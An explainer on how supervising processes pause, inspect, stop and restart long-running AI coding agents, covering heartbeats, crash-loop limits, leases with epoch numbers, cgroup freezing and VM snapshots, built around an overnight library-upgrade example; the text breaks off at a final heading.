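# Pausing, stopping and restarting long-running AI agents: how a supervising process keeps control through interruptions and crashes

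## What a supervised agent consists of and why interrupting it is hard

A long-running AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model works on a task for hours or days, running commands, editing files and sending requests to other services. A second program, the supervisor, starts the agent and watches it. It must also be able to pause the agent, inspect its state, stop it and restart it without losing work or repeating actions. This has become more important as tasks have grown longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of a model from November 2026, describes engineering work that lasts days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others or even more than a thousand. When the earlier Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had carried out a migration in a 50-million-line codebase in a day,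 which would have taken a team over two months by hand. During a run that long, the server may reboot, a connection may drop, or the person who ordered the work may change their mind.

### The agent loop and the parts around it

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so a program has to call it repeatedly to complete a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model's reply contains either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a shell command in a particular folder. The program runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to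 the model. One turn can include hundreds of these rounds.

Codex sends the entire history with every model call, so the model's servers don't need to store anything between calls. The calling program keeps the conversation as a growing list. Interrupting a model call loses only the unfinished reply, but losing the list can mean losing the whole run. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per call. When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so the list doesn't always contain everything that happened.

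Engineers call the code that does all this the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness and divides the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a context manager, the control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for checks and permissions. The model only proposes the next step. The harness determines what the model sees, what it may do, what gets saved and what happens after an error. Any intervention has to happen in the harness or outside it, because the model alone provides no means of control.

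In the simplest arrangement, the supervisor launches the harness as an ordinary program, called the agent subprocess. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes one such supervisor, Symphony. Symphony reads open tasks from a team's issue tracker, gives each task its own directory, launches a Codex agent there, and restarts any agent that crashes or stalls.

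Tool calls often run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limits on files and network access. In Codex, however, Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools that come from separate programs over the Model Context Protocol (a common plug-in standard) have to enforce their own limits, and they would keep running if the sandbox were frozen. Shell commands also start child processes, and some tool calls end at outside services that neither the harness nor the supervisor controls. The remaining part is the session log, an append-only record of everything that happened in a run, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates from the harness and the sandbox so that it survives a crash of either.

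### An overnight library upgrade at 2:40 a.m.

Suppose a team leaves a coding agent to upgrade a library across its repository overnight. Kotliarskyi and colleagues mention a similar job, in which agents upgraded React, a library for web interfaces, after other agents had finished a migration that the upgrade depended on. The team's agent edits the files that use the old version, runs a test suite that takes eight minutes, reads the failures and edits again. Some tests need hardware that the team does not own, so the agent orders a paid test machine through an outside service.

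At 2:40 a.m. two tool calls are open. The test suite has been running for five minutes. The outside service has accepted the order, but its confirmation has not come back. The state of the job is now spread across six places.

| Place | What it holds at 2:40 | If the agent subprocess dies then |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the agent subprocess | The conversation, timers, two open requests | Gone |
| Session log | Every finished step, and the start of the two open calls | Remains, without the two results |
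| Workspace files | A half-upgraded repository | Remain as they are |
| Child process | The running test suite | May run on with nothing to read its result |
| Outside service | An accepted order for a paid machine | Remains, and so does the bill |
| Model provider's servers | Stored computation for the conversation so far | May remain for a while |

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation of a hosting platform, makes the same distinction between memory and storage. Whatever the agent wrote to its database survives a restart, while variables in memory, running timers and open requests do not. The documentation adds that a restart also erases the agent's line of reasoning from memory. If an agent restarts while a 20-minute test pipeline is running, the harness has to use saved messages, a summary or a plan to rebuild the reasoning that led to the pipeline.

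To save work, the provider's servers keep intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and these can affect later decisions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which results left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer part of the request.

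### Pause, inspect, stop, resume

No common standard defines what a supervisor must achieve in these four tasks. The success conditions below are based on vendors' documentation of their own products and on failures that researchers have observed.

A pause, or freeze, has succeeded when the agent starts no new model calls or tool calls, the run can resume from where it stopped, and the supervisor can identify what is still happening elsewhere. The last condition is easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the documentation for its hosted agents, an interrupt cuts off a model response immediately but can take longer to apply while tool calls are running. A supervisor that requests a pause at 2:40, while a test suite is running, might have to wait until the suite ends at 2:43. The cleanest time to pause is at a safe point, a gap between steps when no tool call is half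 done.

Inspecting an agent means reading its state without changing it, and it requires distinguishing cases that look alike. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that lists an agent's threads with their status, context size and cost, along with the files the agent wrote. The status can still be misleading. In the same product, an interrupted turn ends with the same stop reason as a completed one, and Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that a session can be idle while a workflow run, a longer job that the agent started, is still open. By contrast, OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for the protocol that controls Codex, specifies that a turn ends with the status "interrupted" when a client cuts it short.

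A stop has succeeded when nothing the run started can still act and the finished work is safe. Killing the agent subprocess guarantees neither. The test suite may keep running, and somebody still has to cancel the paid machine, or at least learn that it exists. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem inside model servers, where buffered output and outstanding work from an aborted run can still reach the application. Its system first withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything, then cleans up. A supervisor can request a cooperative shutdown, in which the agent finishes, saves its state and exits within a time limit, or it can force a stop, which requires no action from the agent.

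A resumed run should continue from a known state, keep the finished work, start from a correct picture of the world and repeat no effects. An effect is a change that a tool call made in the outside world, such as a sent message or a placed order. These conditions can conflict. If the supervisor returns the upgrade to a state saved at midnight, that state is consistent, but more than two hours of edits are lost and the agent may well order a second machine. If the supervisor continues from 2:40, the edits are kept, but the log contains an order with no recorded result.

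### How an agent differs from an ordinary server process

Programmers have been stopping and restarting software for decades, and supervisors of agents use many of the same tools. Operating systems provide signals, short messages that suspend a process, resume it, request its exit or kill it. Supervision trees, which come from telecommunications software, have parent processes that restart failed children by fixed rules. Rollback recovery, which comes from distributed systems research, resumes a crashed program from its last saved state. These tools work well for a web server or a database, but an agent differs from such programs in four ways that affect how it can be stopped and restarted.

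An agent may take a different next step when given the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The models called tools in much the same order from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments in those calls, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, at 0.69. Yagubyan found that differing arguments did not predict failure. They can complicate recovery, though, because a service that checks for repeated requests may not recognize one if its arguments have changed.

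Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should remove chance from its choice of words, does not solve this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). At temperature zero, one of their setups solved 19.8 percent of the tasks in its worst round and 25.2 percent in its best. Across the study, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Rounding and batching on the model's servers are enough to cause these differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also lists causes outside the model: databases change, tools fail, and the provider may replace the model itself.

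Redoing lost work also takes more time and money than restoring a saved conversation. At the prices Anthropic gives for Fable 5.2, reading in 300,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit of billing) costs $2.40, or six cents if the provider still has the stored computation. Redoing a night's work means paying for all of its model calls again and waiting for the tests again, and thirty runs of an eight-minute suite take four hours. The second attempt may also fail. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average attempt, but solved only 15.5 percent in all five attempts. For the strongest of their three models, the figures were 63.5 and 49.1 percent. The gap is presumably smaller still for the models of late 2026, though nothing suggests that it has closed.

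An agent's run also has effects on outside systems, which restoring a file cannot undo. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on agents that restart from a checkpoint (a saved state from which a run can continue), notes that restoring one resets local state but leaves outside services as they are. Deleting turns from the conversation does not undo a file write or an outbound request, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An ordinary payments server has the same problem and usually protects against it with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once, however often it arrives. *ACRFence* describes how this protection fails when the model writes the identifier. The restored agent retries a bank transfer, the model generates a new identifier, and the bank accepts the retry as a new transaction. In the overnight upgrade, the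 same failure would leave the team paying for two test machines.

The last difference, which has no counterpart in a web server, is that an agent's next action depends on the text in its conversation, and that text may or may not mention the interruption. According to OpenAI's *fix* for repeated turns in Codex (code change 9043), an interrupt used to leave nothing in the history that the model could see. On the next turn, the model had no indication that the earlier work had been cut short, and might repeat actions such as re-opening pull requests (proposals to merge a code change). Codex now adds a hidden message to the history that marks the turn as aborted.

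Even when an agent is told about a change, it may not respond correctly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. Other models overreact. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), some models stopped reasoning almost at once when a message partway through told them to hurry, a reaction the paper calls panic. The reaction was strongest in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and a request to hurry is different from a pause, so the result may not apply to a large agent under a supervisor. Anthropic saw something similar in long-running work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its context limit, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this under the same harness, and the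 resets were no longer useful. Notices and workarounds therefore need to be tested again with each new model.

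## Starting, watching and restarting the agent

A supervisor runs its own loop around the agent's loop. OpenAI's Symphony is the easiest supervisor to study because its specification, published in April 2026, gives exact messages, timeouts and formulas. In the announcement, Kotliarskyi and colleagues call Symphony a reference implementation that OpenAI does not plan to maintain as a product. Each team can change the default numbers, and the announcement includes no measurements of how well the timeouts work.

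Every 30 seconds, Symphony checks the running agents, validates its configuration, fetches open tasks from the issue tracker and launches agents for them, up to a default limit of ten running at once. Because it checks running agents first, it keeps watching them even when a mistake in the configuration file blocks new launches.

### The startup handshake

For the overnight upgrade, Symphony would first check that the working directory belongs to this task and lies inside the folder reserved for task directories. It would then launch the agent there as a subprocess with the command `codex app-server`. The two exchange lines of JSON, a plain-text data format, over the subprocess's standard input and output. Diagnostic messages travel on a separate stream, so warnings cannot corrupt the JSON.

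A process that has started may still be unable to work, so Symphony begins with a handshake. Each side identifies itself, reports its state and waits for the other to confirm, in four messages sent in a fixed order.

The `initialize` request carries the supervisor's name and version and any optional features the supervisor supports. According to OpenAI, the reply contains the identification that Codex will present to other services. The supervisor waits five seconds for this reply, which also shows that the program is running and uses the protocol. The specification has separate error categories for a command that does not exist, a process that exits and a reply that comes too late. A late reply is the hardest to interpret because the program may be hung or the machine may be overloaded.

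The supervisor confirms by sending `initialized`, which gets no reply, and can then send other requests. A request that arrives before the handshake gets the error "Not initialized", and a second `initialize` gets "Already initialized". Both errors point to a fault in how the supervisor tracks the connection's state. Restarting the agent might hide the fault but wouldn't fix it.

The supervisor sends `thread/start` to open a conversation, which Codex calls a thread. The message includes the working directory, the sandbox setting and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask before acting. The reply contains the thread's identifier. The supervisor should save it at once, because continuing the conversation later means sending that identifier in `thread/resume` instead of sending `thread/start` again. A refusal suggests that the program is healthy but cannot work under these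 settings, for example because the installed version does not support the sandbox value. In that case, retrying with the same settings will fail again.

`turn/start` delivers the task. The reply contains an identifier for the turn and the status "inProgress", but the model may not have produced anything yet. An expired login, an exhausted usage limit or a broken connection to the provider can still end the turn with the status "failed" and an error code. An event containing model output is the first good evidence that everything works.

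### Silence and lack of progress

While a turn runs, Codex sends an event whenever something happens, such as a new piece of text or the start of a command. Symphony records the time of the latest event. Every 30 seconds, it kills any agent whose latest event is more than five minutes old and schedules a retry. Symphony detects right away when a process exits, so this rule matters only for agents that are still running but have stopped sending events.

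Such an agent can go unnoticed for five and a half minutes. If a check takes place when it has been silent for exactly 300 seconds, the agent has not yet passed the limit, so the supervisor leaves it running until the next check, at 330 seconds. The first retry follows ten seconds later, so the task goes 340 seconds without a working agent. The gap can be longer if the supervisor's requests to the issue tracker hang, since each may take up to 30 seconds.

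The rule can kill a healthy agent. Codex passes on a command's output as it appears, but a test suite that prints nothing produces no events between its start and its end. In the overnight upgrade, the eight-minute suite started at 2:35. If it prints nothing and no other events occur, Symphony kills the agent between 2:40 and 2:40:30, although the tests would have finished at 2:43. Retrying probably would not help, because the next attempt would run the same suite and hit the same limit.

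Cloudflare's platform removes an agent from memory after about 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity, and waiting for a slow outside service counts as inactivity. To keep the agent in memory during such a wait, a developer has to call a function that keeps resetting the timer.

Raising Symphony's silence limit to ten minutes would let the test suite finish, but a real hang could then last ten and a half minutes. For large projects, *agent operations*, a documentation page for a similar orchestrator, suggests limits of 30 minutes per turn and 31.5 minutes of silence. With those values, the silence limit takes effect only if the turn limit fails. Making the test suite print a line every minute would be simpler than either change.

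The underlying difficulty is that one timer measures both liveness, meaning that the process is running and can communicate, and progress, meaning that its work is advancing. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from October, measures them separately. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals. A status server marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat (25 seconds if the interval is ten seconds), which allows for one lost message. The heartbeat also carries a counter that the agent raises after every completed step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the counter doesn't change for longer than the agent's declared limit, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks that are waiting, for example for a person's approval, do not trigger this.

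Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, because a separate thread can keep sending them while the main loop hangs. The harness must then be able to send heartbeats while a tool runs, since one that waits eight minutes for a command would miss its heartbeats and appear dead. The stall limit also has to exceed eight minutes here, because the counter does not rise until the tests finish. The draft therefore advises setting limits for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task.

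Neither timer catches an agent that is busy but getting nowhere. An agent might change a line, run the tests, see the same failure, undo the change and try something similar. It would send plenty of events, and every completed call would raise the counter. Symphony's default one-hour limit on a turn would end this loop after seven full runs of the test suite, but the limit does not apply if the agent ends its turns normally. Because the task is still open, Symphony then starts another turn, up to 20 per launch, and launches the agent again after that, so the loop could last until morning.

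Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat such loops as a separate class of failure in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. Their tool searches an agent's source code for cycles that can repeat costly operations without an effective bound, and they evaluated it on 6,549 repositories. Harnesses usually look for repetition during the run instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026) studies the source code of eleven coding agents, one of which asks the user what to do after three identical tool calls in a row. This is of little use when nobody is there to answer. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder for the model after five such calls.

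Both harnesses count only consecutive calls that match byte for byte, so changing a single character resets the count. A looping agent probably varies its arguments, as the models in Yagubyan's tests did between runs. The loop in the example would go undetected because each edit is slightly different. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing the latest action and its result with a window of earlier ones, measuring the similarity in meaning between recent actions, or tracking a task-specific measure of progress. It also suggests a hard cap, for example 25 steps, but warns that this loses work on tasks that need more steps.

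For the upgrade, a task-specific measure seems best. The supervisor could count failing tests or files that still use the old library. The orchestrator described in *agent operations* uses a cruder measure and stops after three consecutive runs in which the agent changed no files. It would keep running if the agent made a new useless edit each time.

### Telling a crash from an orderly exit

Scion is Google's system for running coding agents in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. It uses the exit code, a number that a process leaves when it ends, to determine why an agent ended. Google Cloud's *Agent Lifecycle* describes three outcomes. An agent that exits with code 0 enters the phase "stopped". An agent that used up its allowance of turns, model calls or time also enters "stopped", with the note "limits_exceeded". An agent that exits with any other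 nonzero code enters the phase "error", with a message such as "Agent crashed with exit code 137". By convention, 137 means that something killed the process by force, often because the machine ran out of memory.

Scion reports crashes without relying on the process that crashed. The harness runs inside tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, so Scion uses a helper to recover the harness's real exit code. If the container dies before the helper can report, Scion's central server infers the crash from the container's exit code, which the host machine sends in one of its regular messages.

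An agent's recorded phase determines what happens the next time it starts. Google Cloud's *Scion Concepts* lists the normal sequence as created, provisioning, cloning, starting, running, stopping and stopped, and says an agent can leave this sequence by entering the "suspended" or "error" phase. If the phase is "suspended", Scion continues the old conversation. If it is "stopped" or "error", Scion opens a new one, whichever command the user typed.

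A second field shows what a running agent is doing, such as thinking, executing or waiting for input. Its value is "stalled" when heartbeats still arrive but Scion has detected no activity for five minutes. Scion then waits five more minutes before it suspends the agent, provided that the container is alive and the harness can resume a conversation. The next message wakes the agent. An eight-minute test suite would finish in time, but Scion would shut down the container during a twelve-minute suite and lose the test run. The conversation would be kept under Docker. On Kubernetes or Cloud Run, it could be lost too, because the agent's home directory may disappear with the container.

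An exit code of 0 shows only that the process ended in an orderly way. The harness would exit cleanly even if the model had given up or wrongly concluded that the upgrade was complete. Symphony therefore checks the tracker about a second after a clean exit and launches another session if the task is still open. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which a worker's report can only mark an attempt as ready for checking, and completing the task requires evidence from an independent source. Symphony's check doesn't meet this standard because the agent usually updates the task's status itself. A passing test run started by the supervisor would be better evidence.

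### Restart delays, limits and parking

After a failure, Symphony waits min(10 s × 2^(n−1), 300 s) before retry number n. The first five delays are therefore 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and every later delay is five minutes. The growing delay keeps a failing agent from flooding the model provider with requests. However, the specification sets no limit on the number of attempts. If a login expires at 11 p.m. and every attempt fails immediately, Symphony will have launched the agent about a hundred times by 7 a.m.

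Erlang/OTP, the telecommunications platform on which Symphony's reference implementation runs, limits how often a supervisor may restart its child processes. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* gives a default of one restart in five seconds. If a child needs more than that, the supervisor terminates all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts the whole group or gives up as well. The limit is meant to stop a process from dying repeatedly for the same reason, and restarting a larger part of the system may clear a fault that lay outside the child.

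The default limit of one restart in five seconds does not suit slow restarts. Symphony waits at least ten seconds after a failure, so its retries alone would never exceed that limit. The counting window has to be longer than several delays, but Erlang's documentation warns against making it very long. With a limit of five restarts per hour, for example, a burst of five uses up the allowance, and one unrelated crash almost an hour later makes the supervisor give up. Limits at different levels also multiply. If two levels of supervisors each allow ten restarts, a failing child may restart a hundred times.

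Some agent supervisors use a simpler rule and park an agent that keeps crashing, refusing to start it until a person steps in. Bernstein's *Agent crash loops and the parked state* describes an orchestrator that allows three restarts in 60 seconds and parks the agent at the next failure. It waits only 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds between attempts, so an agent that crashes at launch can be parked within seconds. The usual causes are a missing program, a bad configuration or an expired token, which a restart can't fix. An operator has to find the cause and release the agent with a command.

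In *Wactorz* (2026), by contrast, a system in which a language model writes the code of small agents, the supervisor never stops trying to restart a crashed agent. After repeated crashes, the delay between attempts grows to minutes and then to as much as an hour. The reasoning is that an outage usually ends, whereas an agent that is no longer restarted would stay down until someone noticed. If an agent's code does not compile, the system reports this to the user instead of restarting the agent.

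Which rule works better depends on why the agent failed. If the model provider goes down for ten minutes at midnight and the agent exits at every launch, Bernstein's rule would park the upgrade almost immediately, and the team would lose a night's work. But if the login has expired, retrying every hour won't help. A supervisor could use the error codes from the handshake and the turn to decide, retrying after a lost connection and parking after a rejected login. Symphony records different reasons for failure but applies the same delay formula to all of them.

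Short windows also miss slow crash loops. An agent that runs out of memory eight minutes into every attempt never fails three times in 60 seconds. *Orchestrator Tick Loop Lifecycle*, from the same project as *agent operations*, covers this case with a count of all runs for a task. The count never resets, and the orchestrator stops when the count reaches a set maximum.

### Continuing the conversation or starting fresh

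A restarted agent can continue its old conversation or begin a new one. Continuing preserves the reasoning so far, and it makes sense when the interruption came from outside, such as a reboot or a dropped connection. Starting fresh is better when the conversation is part of the problem. *Building Symphony*, an account by the engineer who built the system, explains that Symphony limits the number of turns per thread because the existing context can keep a model stuck forever. When a task has gone badly wrong, the engineer rewrites its description and moves it to a status called "Rework". The agent then starts from scratch, with instructions to avoid the old approach.

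After a crash or a stall, Symphony opens a new thread but keeps the working directory. In the overnight upgrade, the new agent would find a half-converted repository and have no memory of the earlier work. Symphony passes the attempt number to the prompt template, so a team can add an instruction for retries, such as reviewing the existing changes before making new ones. The files show at least part of what the previous agent did, but they may not show the order for a test machine.

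### Claims, leases and epoch numbers

A supervisor must also keep two agents from working on the same task. Symphony keeps a list of claimed tasks in memory. A task stays on the list while its agent runs or a retry is pending, and Symphony removes it when someone closes the task or it disappears from the tracker. Only one process changes this list, so two launches cannot overlap.

The list is not enough when agents run on other machines, because a silent agent may be dead or only out of contact. Google Cloud's *API Reference* says that when Scion shows an agent as offline, the cause is often an expired authentication token that the agent failed to refresh. Such an agent may still be working.

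Supervisors can handle this with a lease, a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose agent A holds a 60-second lease on the upgrade and renews it at 3:00:00. Five seconds later, its machine freezes. At 3:01:00 the lease expires, and the supervisor starts agent B. At 3:01:30 agent A's machine recovers. Agent A resumes where it left off and pushes its edits to the shared repository, overwriting agent B's work.

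*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a flaw in leases for ordinary software. A program that pauses for longer than its lease can resume and write anyway, because it has not detected that the lease expired. Checking the lease just before each write does not fully solve the problem, since the pause can fall between the check and the write.

The solution is an epoch number, which the supervisor raises each time it hands the task to a new agent. Agent A has number 7 and agent B has number 8, and each sends its number with every write. The server that holds the shared repository rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Hazelcast, a distributed data platform, uses the same technique in its locks and calls the number a "fencing token". As Jarmak points out, agent A behaves correctly given the information it has, since it was never told that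 it had lost the task. Only a check at the receiving end can stop its writes. Agent B's writes carry the current number but must still pass the normal checks.

If agent B has not written anything by 3:01:30, the server has not yet received number 8 and would still accept agent A's late write. The supervisor should therefore register the new number with the server before it starts agent B.

*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, also specifies what happens when an unresponsive agent returns. Its root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeat intervals, with a default of 60 seconds. If the agent returns and sends a command that has an expired lease or is based on an outdated version of the shared state, the root agent rejects the command. The returning agent must then load the current state and request a new authorization.

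Epoch numbers protect only the services that check them. An ordinary file system does not check them, so if both agents use the same working directory, agent A's late edits will be mixed with agent B's. The supervisor must either confirm that agent A has ended or give agent B a separate copy of the files. The company that rents out the test machine will not check epoch numbers either, so orders to it have to pass through an effect gate, a separate program that can hold or refuse them.

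### When the supervisor crashes

Symphony keeps its list of running agents, its claims and its retry timers in memory, so it loses them all if it crashes. After a restart, it rebuilds what it needs from the issue tracker and the disk. It deletes the working directories of closed tasks, fetches the open tasks and launches agents for them. This design needs no database, but it loses the retry counts, so an agent in a crash loop goes back to a ten-second delay. More seriously, an old agent subprocess may still be running after the supervisor crashes, and Symphony doesn't check for one at startup. It could then launch a second agent in a directory where the first is still editing.

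Other systems have partial remedies. The example code in *Agent Lifecycle Management*, from the documentation of the Sagents agent library, checks whether an agent with the same identifier is already running before it starts one. *Wactorz* saves its list of agents to storage, so they all return after a reboot. The orchestrator in *Orchestrator Tick Loop Lifecycle* also loses its failure counters when it restarts, but it can still read the total number of runs from a database. In *HearthNet*, when an agent that manages others fails, the root agent uses a stored log to sort the failed agent's subtasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It reissues an in-flight subtask only if another live agent can do the work and get a new lease.

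No published specification contains the whole procedure, but these parts combine into a reasonable one. The restarted supervisor first raises the epoch numbers, which it must have kept in permanent storage, and registers them with the services that check them, so old agents can no longer write to those services. Next it goes through its saved list of agents, looks for each process and ends any that survived. It then compares the log with the tracker to find out which tasks were in progress. It launches new agents only after these steps, using the saved retry counts.

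### Testing the loop

A team can test most of this without a language model by replacing the agent with a short script that uses the same protocol and is written to fail. With Symphony's defaults, the supervisor should respond as follows.

| What the script does | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Never answers `initialize` | The attempt fails after 5 s, and a retry follows 10 s later |
| Exits immediately at every launch | Retries follow after 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 300 s |
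| Starts a turn, then sends nothing | Symphony kills it 300 to 330 s after the last event |
| Sends an event every minute but never finishes | The turn fails after 1 h |
| Ends its turn while the task is still open | Another turn starts on the same thread, up to 20 in total |

Shorter timeouts speed up these tests, but the team should also run its real test suite once with the production values. Otherwise, the team won't find out if the supervisor kills healthy agents after five minutes.

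Two further tests cover situations that Symphony's specification leaves open. In one, the tester kills the supervisor while an agent is running, restarts the supervisor and counts the agents working on the task. In the other, the tester freezes an agent for 90 seconds, lets a replacement start and then wakes the original agent. The shared repository should reject the original agent's next write.

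Jarmak advises stating the expected result before each kill and choosing kill points that range from before the work starts to after its result is saved. The most revealing point comes after an action takes effect outside the system but before it is recorded, as with the order for the test machine at 2:40. A test also has to confirm that the mechanism being tested ran. In one of Jarmak's experiments, a setup meant to use subagents ran about 200 times without starting any.

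Timing faults are harder to provoke. In March 2026, Symphony's developers fixed one that could occur when the supervisor cancelled a retry timer whose message was already in the queue. The old message could then use up a newer retry. The developers gave each retry its own token so that the supervisor ignores messages from old timers. A test for this kind of fault has to deliver the old message late on purpose, because the fault may not occur by chance in many nights of normal operation.

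## Ways to pause an agent and what each leaves running

A supervisor can pause an agent at four levels. The operating system can stop the agent's processes, the host can suspend the whole virtual machine, the harness can halt between steps, or the agent framework can wait for a person's approval. In the overnight upgrade, none of these stops the outside order for the test machine.

### Stopping the processes

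Linux stops a process with the signal SIGSTOP and continues it with SIGCONT. A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGSTOP, so the signal works almost at once, even on a harness that has hung. But if the supervisor sends it only to the harness, the test suite keeps running, because it is a separate process. The suite's output collects in a pipe, which holds 64 KiB by default, and the suite stalls only if the pipe fills.

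A model request that the harness has already sent also continues. The provider's servers finish the reply and presumably bill for it, but the connection may have closed by the time the harness resumes. The clock also keeps running during the pause. If the harness allows ten minutes for a command and the pause lasts an hour, it may report a timeout as soon as it resumes, even though the command finished long ago.

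During a deliberate pause, the supervisor should also renew the agent's lease itself and suspend its own silence limit, so that it doesn't kill the agent for being silent.

SIGSTOP and SIGCONT can also disrupt the programs they act on. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer*, a parent process can see that its child has stopped, and a process can catch SIGCONT and react to it. In its example, a user starts one bash shell inside another, then stops and continues the inner shell, and both shells exit. Coding agents do much of their work through shells, so a supervisor that pauses them with these signals could end a command instead of suspending it.

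The control-group freezer avoids this problem. A control group is a set of processes that Linux manages together. When the supervisor writes 1 to the group's `cgroup.freeze` file, the kernel stops every process in the group and in all groups below it, and the processes cannot detect the pause. If the harness and the test suite are both in the group, both would stop. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, freezing may take some time, and the kernel changes an entry called `frozen` to 1 when it has finished. The supervisor should wait for that change. It can still kill a frozen process. Docker's pause command uses the same freezer to stop all the processes in a container.

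Tool servers outside the group keep running, and frozen processes keep their memory, so many waiting agents can use a lot of it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for training agents that runs up to 3,200 containers on one server. When a training job loses its graphics processors to another job, the platform pauses the job's containers with Docker and swaps out their memory. To resume a container, it starts loading the memory back and then unfreezes the processes. Huang and colleagues did not measure how long this takes.

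Any request to a paused DSec sandbox resumes it automatically. This is convenient for training but would defeat a pause meant to hold an agent for inspection. If a harness outside the sandbox is still running, its next tool call ends the pause. A supervisor should therefore halt the harness before freezing the sandbox.

### Suspending the whole machine

A host can save a virtual machine's memory and files to storage and then release the hardware. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, says pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory and resuming takes about one second. Everything in memory comes back, so the upgrade's test suite would continue from the middle of a test. E2B does not charge for computing during a pause, and it keeps the saved machine until the customer deletes it or a retention limit they set expires. On its Pro plan, a sandbox can run for at most 24 hours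 without a pause, so an agent that works for days has to pause at least once a day.

The pause breaks network connections. Clients connected to the sandbox have to reconnect, and the agent's own open requests will probably fail too. In the upgrade, the order confirmation could arrive while the machine is in storage. The resumed harness would then detect only a broken connection and might repeat the order.

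The host can also reject a pause request. E2B may do this while a server is still finishing the previous snapshot of the same sandbox. The sandbox then keeps running, and the supervisor has to try again. When a sandbox reaches its time limit, E2B tries to pause it automatically, retrying for up to about two minutes. If the server still rejects the pause, E2B saves only the files. The next resume then reboots the machine, so the agent subprocess and its test run are lost. E2B records which kind of pause took place, and the supervisor should check this record before assuming the processes are still there.

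Whether a snapshot is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (August 2026) covers 35,037 sessions of coding agents in production. The median session spent only 20 percent of its lifetime running the model or tools, and most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes. The sandbox stayed allocated throughout. At E2B's speeds, saving and restoring a machine with 4 GiB of memory takes about 17 seconds, which is over a quarter of a one-minute wait but less than 3 percent of a ten-minute one.

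### Halting the harness at a safe point

The supervisor can instead ask the harness to finish its current step and not start another. It may have to wait as long as the longest tool call takes, and a harness that has hung will never reach the end of its step.

samwillis (2026), in *Add signal-driven agent controls*, proposed commands of this kind for the agent runtime of Electric, a software project. They have the names of Unix signals but work differently. In the proposal, SIGSTOP lets the current model call and step finish, then pauses the agent and leaves its queued work alone. SIGINT aborts the model call immediately, but the agent may go straight on to the next item in its queue. A "Stop immediately" command combines the two, so that the agent drops the current reply and also stays paused. If SIGINT arrives while the agent is idle, the runtime ignores it, because it could otherwise abort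 the next run by mistake.

In this design, a new message wakes a paused agent, but work that was already waiting does not. A colleague who sends the agent a question would unintentionally end the pause.

A supervisor that only needs the sandbox to be still can act without waiting for the model. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of a sandbox between tool calls and can do so while the model is generating its next reply. Snapshots taken then add less delay to the run.

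Pausing an agent between tool calls can leave a background job running if a finished call started one. *TenonAgent* (2026) gives stricter conditions for a system that removes the sandbox between actions and rebuilds it later. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox. Each action must run as a new process, and any files that later actions need must be in designated folders. Every process from the latest action must have ended, with its result recorded. If a workflow depends on a background server, the system keeps the sandbox running. The upgrade could meet these conditions at 2:43, when the tests end, unless the agent needs a database server that the test suite started.

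Scion can suspend all agents in a project with one command, but according to Google Cloud, the command skips agents whose harness cannot resume a conversation. An operator who uses it in an emergency should therefore check which agents are still running.

### Waiting for a person's approval

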